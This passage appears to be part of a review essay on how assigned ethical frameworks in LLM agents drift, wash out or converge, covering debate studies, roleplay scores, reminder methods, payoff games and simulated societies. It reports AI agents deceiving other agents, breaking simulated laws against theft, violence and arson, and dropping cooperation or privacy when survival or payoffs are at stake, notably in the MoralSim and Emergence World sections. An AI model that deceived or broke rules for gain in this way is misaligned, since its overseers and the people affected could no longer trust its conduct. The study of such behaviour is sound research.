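The debates began in roughly the same region, but each model's replies moved towards their own area. This also happened when the copies had no assigned side. Ko and Geiping call these areas attractor-like because a model tended to end up there whatever the topic or role.

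When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated itself. The change ranged from 68% closer to slightly further apart. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano moved furthest towards its partners' usual endpoints, and Claude Haiku moved least. Much of what the models picked up from each other was style, such as Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself.

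Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to soften their opinions, whichever side they argued, and GPT models assigned to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. xAI's Grok 4.1 kept its strong opinions, even as its replies for and against became similar in wording. A researcher who compared only the wording of two agents' logs could therefore conclude that their ethics had converged when they still disagreed about what to do.

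### How low drift can hide early wash-out

An agent can also lose its assigned values before anyone takes the first measurement. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built simulated societies in which about 1,200 agents received the backgrounds and values of real respondents to the World Values Survey, a global survey of people's beliefs. Their values varied along two dimensions, from traditional to secular and from survival (a concern with security) to self-expression. Each agent had about six conversations, on topics such as retirement age and farm water limits, and kept a memory of earlier ones.

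A judge model compared each agent's values in its first two conversations with its assigned values. The researchers then used those conversations, rather than the assigned values, as the baseline for measuring drift.

| Model | Expressed assigned values at first (%) | Drifted later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1 | 6.4 |

More than half of these agents did not show their assigned values even at the start, although the drift rates alone would make their values look very stable. The overall mix of values in the societies was distorted too. The share of agents with moderate values on both dimensions fell from 19.8% in the assigned population to between 6.6% and 13.0% in the final one, while the share with traditional, survival-oriented values rose from 10.3% to between 18.4% and 39.2%. Since few individuals drifted later, most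 of this distortion must already have been present in the first two conversations.

The drift measure was also rather insensitive because it compared the first two conversations with the complete history, which included those two. With about six conversations per agent, they made up roughly a third of the history.

Suppose the hospital expects its deontological agent to report 90 of 100 unaudited errors and its utilitarian agent to report 50. At the first test, after a week of work, they report 80 and 76. A year later they report 79 and 77. Each agent's count changed by only one over the year, but the gap between them was already 4 at the first test, not the expected 40. The prompts may have lost their effect during the first week, or they may never have taken effect. Testing both agents before their first task would show which happened.

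The rest of the persona contributed to the failure. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and left only the values in a smaller test, the share of agents that expressed their values rose to 71% for GPT-4o and 68.3% for Gemini, but only to 39% for Gemma. In the main experiment, an instruction to be persuasive was the strongest predictor of failure. A framework prompt may therefore work better without demographic details or an instruction to be persuasive, contrary to the practice of turning a theory into a detailed character.

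### Starting points that hold less well

Some characters, especially villains, are hard for models to adopt at all. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked leading models to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points for words or actions that did not fit the character. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains.

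Scores fell most between flawed characters and egoists, so the models had difficulty with selfishness even without outright malice. Among villains, hypocrisy and deceit brought some of the largest deductions. The models often replaced scheming with open aggression. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 turned a battle of wits between two manipulators into a shouting match.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, which discourages deceit and selfishness. However, they compared different models rather than versions of one model with and without that training. The scenes were also short, so the scores measure how well a model adopts a character but not how long it maintains it.

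If the explanation is right, the default could pull harder on some frameworks than on others. Developers train assistants to be honest, so reporting a billing error fits the default character. The utilitarian agent has to conceal something when it stays silent about €43,200, even if patients benefit, so it might account for most of the convergence. But a return to the default is not inevitable. MicroVerse's ruthless agents gained few rules that protected others, and utilitarian rewards had the largest effect of the three in *MoralReason*.

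### What a reminder restores

The simplest defence against a fading framework is to restate it. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns each. Four models played a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) telling a friend about the school day. Judges rated the student's visible symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54, and the models started at about 27.

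| Reminder | Final score | Reduction in the rate of decline (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27 |
| Full persona again | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38 |
| Instruction on specific behaviours | 18.9 | 87 |

The reductions apply from the point when reminders could first take effect. None of the methods stopped the decline. Each reminder was in the context for only one reply, and its effect wore off quickly. When the full persona was repeated on a fixed schedule, scores rose by an average of 0.8 points over intervals with a reminder and fell by 5.2 over intervals without one. Waiting to give a reminder until the persona had visibly drifted worked no better overall than using a fixed schedule.

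The specific instructions worked best, but they also had an advantage in the test. A monitoring model saw the same 18 symptoms that the judges would rate, with a target and a current score for each, and told the student which behaviours to increase or reduce. This is a good way to raise the ratings, so the better ratings are weaker evidence that the student had recovered the character behind them.

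The same doubt applies to a reminder that restores the default. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange that told drifted coding agents, among other things, "You don't have aesthetic preferences". Scores rose to near the maximum for nearly all models, but the reminder had already given them the answer to questions about favourite languages. On a separate test of following strict output formats, the reminder helped no more than a similar exchange that didn't mention a persona.

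When Xiang adjusted models to give their instructions more weight as the text got longer, the models followed the instructions better but also began to echo them.

Lu and colleagues stabilised models without written instructions, by keeping their internal activity within a normal range along the Assistant Axis. This reduced harmful and bizarre responses without making the models less capable. But the method keeps models close to their default character, so it could weaken any ethical framework that depends on moving away from that character.

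To find out whether a reminder preserves a framework or only its vocabulary, researchers would have to test decisions that the reminder does not mention. They could restate the deontological prompt and then give the agent an unaudited billing error. If the agent started using the word "duty" again but did not honestly report the error, the reminder would have restored only the language. If it did report the error, they could add a written agreement between the hospital and its suppliers to ignore discrepancies under €50. An agent that reasons from what the hospital owes could then let a €30 error pass, while one that had only relearned to report errors would probably still report it.

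## Payoffs, scarcity and other agents

An agent's surroundings can change what it does while its ethical framework stays the same. Suppose the hospital's budget halves. The €43,200 from an under-billed invoice now buys treatment that patients would otherwise miss, so a utilitarian agent that used to report 60 of 100 unaudited errors might report only 30. The deontological agent still reports 90, so the gap between them doubles from 30 to 60. A generous grant could instead raise the utilitarian agent's count to 80 and shrink the gap to 10.

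Someone who saw only the counts might call these changes amplification and wash-out. Other agents can produce similar changes when an agent copies their behaviour or when they affect which agents survive.

### When the right act costs money

Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, tested nine models in MoralSim, a set of repeated two-player games in which the moral choice costs the player something. One is the prisoner's dilemma. The other is the public goods game, in which player $i$ starts a round with $E$, contributes $c_i$ to a shared pool and ends with

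$$p_i = E - c_i + \frac{a\sum_j c_j}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of players and $a$, which lies between 1 and $N$, is the factor by which the pool grows. With two players and $a = 1.5$, a €10 contribution returns €7.50 to each player, so the contributor loses €2.50 and the pair gains €5.

The researchers set both games in three moral contexts and also ran a neutral version without one. In the moral contexts, business partners could misreport their earnings despite a contract to report them truthfully, rival AI companies could violate users' privacy, and rival manufacturers could make a cheap but polluting cleaner. The opponent always cooperated or always defected, and in half of the set-ups the run ended if the model's payoff fell below a survival threshold. The models received no ethical framework or explicit goal, but they could reread their reflections from the last three rounds.

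The table's last column covers the moral contexts and counts only rounds in which at least one available choice would have put the model below the threshold.

| Model | Cooperation, neutral version (%) | Cooperation, moral contexts (%) | Stayed above survival threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 | 53.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 | 75.9 |
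| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9 | 48.7 | 72.0 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 | 69.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 | 90.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 | 100 |

A moral context made every model more cooperative, but none cooperated consistently. All nine cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game. Backmann and colleagues suggest this is because the prisoner's dilemma rules out partial contributions, which GPT-4o often made, and because spelling out the gains from defection may make defection look legitimate. All nine also cooperated less when their survival was at risk, much as scarce power led to more rule-breaking in DECIDE-SIM.

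Most models cooperated most in the contract setting and least in the privacy setting. If harm to outsiders were what mattered, we would expect more cooperation in the privacy setting than in the contract setting, because privacy violations hurt the public, while breaking the contract hurts only the other player. The models may have been responding to the relationship between the players, who are partners in the contract setting and competitors in the other two.

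The opponent's behaviour affected some models much more than others. When the researchers used the experimental conditions to predict cooperation, it accounted for 37% of the conditions' total importance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9% for Llama. Two copies of Claude facing different opponents could therefore appear to have different ethics. MoralSim also scores every defection as immoral, even when the opponent has already broken the contract, though some deontologists would say that the breach releases the other side.

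MoralSim doesn't compare ethical frameworks, and the main ones hardly conflict in its privacy version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies compete for 100 potential users. If both respect privacy, they split the users evenly. If only one violates it, that company takes 75. If both do, a scandal reduces the total to 60. Violating privacy never increases the companies' combined total, and it harms the public. A utilitarian and a deontologist should both refuse, whatever the rival does. Low scores in this game therefore show how far payoffs can draw a model away from conduct that both frameworks support. Strong enough pressure of this kind would make two agents with different frameworks behave more alike by pushing both towards the same profitable act.

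### Which agents are left

The models that cooperated most in MoralSim were also the most likely to fall below the survival threshold. A company that kept only the models above the threshold would end up with the less cooperative ones, even though no model had changed.

Selection of this kind can widen or narrow the gap between frameworks without changing how any surviving copy behaves. Suppose the hospital runs three copies of each agent. The deontological copies report 80, 90 and 100 errors, averaging 90, and the utilitarian copies report 40, 60 and 80, averaging 60. If the hospital shuts down every copy that reports fewer than 70, one utilitarian copy remains and the gap falls from 30 to 10. Suppose instead that the finance department runs the utilitarian copies and shuts down the one that reports most, while the compliance department runs the deontological copies and shuts down the one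 that reports least. The gap then grows from 30 to 45.

MoralSim's fixed opponents never refused to deal with a defector. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, let agents choose their partners, and selfish agents did badly. The researchers simulated a band of hunter-gatherers using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Each run began with two agents of each of four moral types:

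- Universal agents help everyone and never rob or fight, even when others exploit them.
- Reciprocal agents help those who would help them in return.
- Kin-focused agents help relatives and may rob or kill anyone else.
- Selfish agents try to live long and have many children, but do nothing to raise them.

These types don't match the four ethical frameworks. The universal type, for example, combines a utilitarian's concern for everyone with an absolute ban on violence that is closer to deontology.

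Agents gain health from plants and from hunting, which works best in groups. Whoever kills an animal gets all the meat and decides whether to share it. Agents can also talk, give away health, rob, fight and reproduce. They die of old age after about 20 steps at most, and a run lasts 80 steps, so any agents alive at the end are descendants of the original eight. The table shows how many runs ended with at least one living agent of each type.

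| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: plentiful food, two rounds of talk before each action, visible moral types | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| One round of talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Hidden moral types | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

In the baseline, kin-focused agents benefited from universal agents' generosity and spent their own surplus on their families. When food was scarce, other agents avoided the kin-focused agents, and reciprocal agents did well by sharing only with those who shared back. Selfish agents recognised each other as rivals and attacked each other first, which Zhou and colleagues call "self-purging". With only one round of talk before a hunt, kin-focused agents often didn't get the firm promises of help they wanted, so they stayed out of the hunt.

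When moral types were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook cooperative agents for selfish ones and lost useful partners. Universal agents avoided this problem because they helped everyone and their behaviour was hard to mistake for hostility. Kin-focused agents seemed generous until others had dealt with them long enough to see that they helped only their families. A purchasing agent usually can't see a supplier's moral type either, so it could do worse with a policy that depends on judging suppliers than with one that treats them all alike.

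Two design choices limit what this simulation can show about path dependence. Children inherit their parents' moral type unchanged, and agents check at every step that their plans fit that type. The simulation can therefore show one type replacing another, but not whether an agent would keep its moral outlook if nothing reinforced it. At the hospital, the equivalent would be a permanent framework prompt, a reminder before every invoice and an exact copy of the prompt in each new agent.

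The check was part of a reflection step that also corrected facts and formatting. With that step, another model identified an agent's type from its behaviour 89% of the time. Without it, the figure fell to 84%, so the agents probably kept to their types a little less closely.

The inheritance rule also makes the population's evolution path-dependent. Each type starts with only two agents, and no mutation can bring a type back after it dies out. A few failed hunts early in a run could eliminate a moral type for good, even if it would have done well in the long run.

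Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality are the most stable and that selection strongly disfavours selfishness. Their results support this only loosely, because reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones in the baseline. The selfish agents also failed partly because of how they were defined, since newborns start with 3 of a possible 40 health points and selfish parents don't feed them.

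The three other settings had only four runs each. A type with a true survival rate of 47% would survive all four runs about 5% of the time. Kin-focused agents survived in six of eight baseline runs and in none of the four runs with scarce food, but even this difference could be luck. If scarcity made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time. Their success in the baseline is better supported, because they were the dominant type in 18 of 24 runs across three models.

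The runs may also have ended too early. Zhou and colleagues chose 80 steps because usually no more than one type remains by then. But the table shows an average of 1.7 types remaining per run, so the competition was evidently still going on in several runs.

### Learning from an example

Agents can also become more alike because they copy the same example. Liao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *How do Role Models Shape Collective Morality?*, adapted the hunter-gatherer simulation to study this. Seven followers, all running on GPT-4o, lived for 30 days alongside Elder Yuri, an agent that consistently shared food and formed alliances. Some followers started with a cooperative type and others with a selfish one. Each evening they reflected on the day's events, compared their conduct with Yuri's and updated how much they valued four kinds of action. The researchers combined these values into a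 score from −4 to +4:

$$\text{score} = (V_{\text{ally}} + V_{\text{share}}) - (V_{\text{exploit}} + V_{\text{rob}})$$

They also tested three changes to the set-up. In the first, Yuri's cooperation always failed. In the second, a story presented his success as the result of gifts that nobody else had. In the third, the followers didn't reflect on his example. The table gives average scores for the first five days and the last five.

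| Set-up | Cooperative followers | Selfish followers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuri succeeds | 0.26 → 0.90 | −0.16 → 0.88 | 0.42 → 0.02 |
| Yuri fails | −0.62 → 0.73 | −0.65 → −0.60 | 0.03 → 1.33 |
| Yuri succeeds through unique gifts | −0.59 → 0.63 | −0.71 → −0.21 | 0.12 → 0.84 |
| Yuri succeeds, no reflection on him | −0.62 → 0.68 | −0.61 → −0.06 | −0.01 → 0.74 |

When Yuri succeeded, the difference between the two groups almost disappeared. When he failed, the cooperative followers still moved towards cooperation but the selfish ones hardly changed, so the groups differed greatly. The selfish followers seem to have copied his behaviour because it worked, not because they thought it was right.

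Scores in the first row start much higher than in the others, and Liao and colleagues don't explain why, so the sizes of the changes are hard to compare across rows. They ran each set-up only three times. Sharing also contributed little to Yuri's success, since he began with 396 health points and the followers with 24. The scores are the agents' own ratings, but their behaviour changed in the same direction, with robbery and exploitation falling by about 65% in the first set-up.

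In another version of the game, the researchers turned Yuri into a selfish agent who robbed others from day 15. Both groups became less cooperative at first. The cooperative followers then recovered, while the selfish ones kept getting more selfish. The shared example had apparently hidden the difference between the groups without removing it, perhaps because each agent's profile still described its original type.

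When the researchers added a rival example, Warlord Korg, a leader who believed in power, both groups ended up less cooperative than they had been with Yuri alone.

At the hospital, both purchasing agents might read the records of a third agent that managers often praise. The utilitarian agent could start reporting more errors if the third agent reports every one, while the deontological agent could start reporting fewer if managers praise the third agent for savings. Either change would narrow the gap in reporting between the two agents, but a deontologist has no reason to treat another agent's success as evidence that it acted rightly. The original gap might return a month after the third agent's records disappear.

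### The same rules in five worlds

Payoffs, imitation and selection all operate at once in Emergence World, a simulated town in which agents must earn energy to stay alive. The company Emergence AI filled five copies of the town with ten agents each. The copies had the same roles, starting conditions and rules against theft, violence, arson and deception, and differed only in the models used. The crime counts below come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The deception counts come from the technical paper, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), and cover cases the researchers could verify, such as an agent begging for credits while secretly holding some.

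| Model | Crimes | Agents alive after 15 days | Verified deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Claude agents broke no law against theft, violence or arson, but they had the highest number of verified deceptions. That number excludes 11 cases in which they deceived others as part of declared experiments. Angelo's (2026) Fortune report, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, covers the crimes and the extinctions but not the deception. A researcher comparing ethical frameworks could make the same mistake by counting only the offences that are easiest to log.

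Comparing models in these worlds shows that agents with different default characters behave differently under the same rules. Akkil and colleagues also report that small differences on the first day grew into very different behaviour by the second week. But the models differed throughout the run, so the growing difference doesn't show that early events caused the later behaviour. The same limitation applies when a framework prompt stays in place.

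The published figures come from one representative run of each world. Emergence AI says it ran each version several times and saw the same broad pattern, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between no crimes and hundreds. The finer comparisons are much less certain, because the ten agents in each world trade, vote and fight with each other, which makes a world closer to a single observation than to ten independent tests of a model. Even the basic counts are uncertain, since the technical paper's breakdown for the mixed world adds up to 237 violations, not 352, with no explanation for the difference.

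The mixed world offers some evidence that neighbours affect how agents behave. Violations made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions when they lived only with each other, but 0.4% in the mixed world. Gemini's rate was 5.3% alone and 4.2% in the mixed world, while Claude's rose from zero to 0.04%. Emergence AI describes Claude's increase as peaceful agents adopting coercive tactics from their neighbours, but the technical paper records only three violations in the Claude agents' 8,168 actions, all by one agent.

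Grok's tenfold drop is harder to dismiss, although it too comes from one run. The Grok agents may have copied calmer neighbours or had fewer attacks to answer. Researchers could move a Grok agent, with its memories, from the mixed world into a new Grok-only world. If its violation rate stayed near 0.4%, its restraint would have carried over. A rise to about 4.6% would suggest that the mixed world had kept the rate down.

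Crime in the mixed world rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler explanation, from Emergence AI's own account, is that the count stopped rising when seven of the ten agents died. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 violations in the technical paper's breakdown, and Mira eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal. Losing agents like these could make a town peaceful even if the survivors behaved as before.
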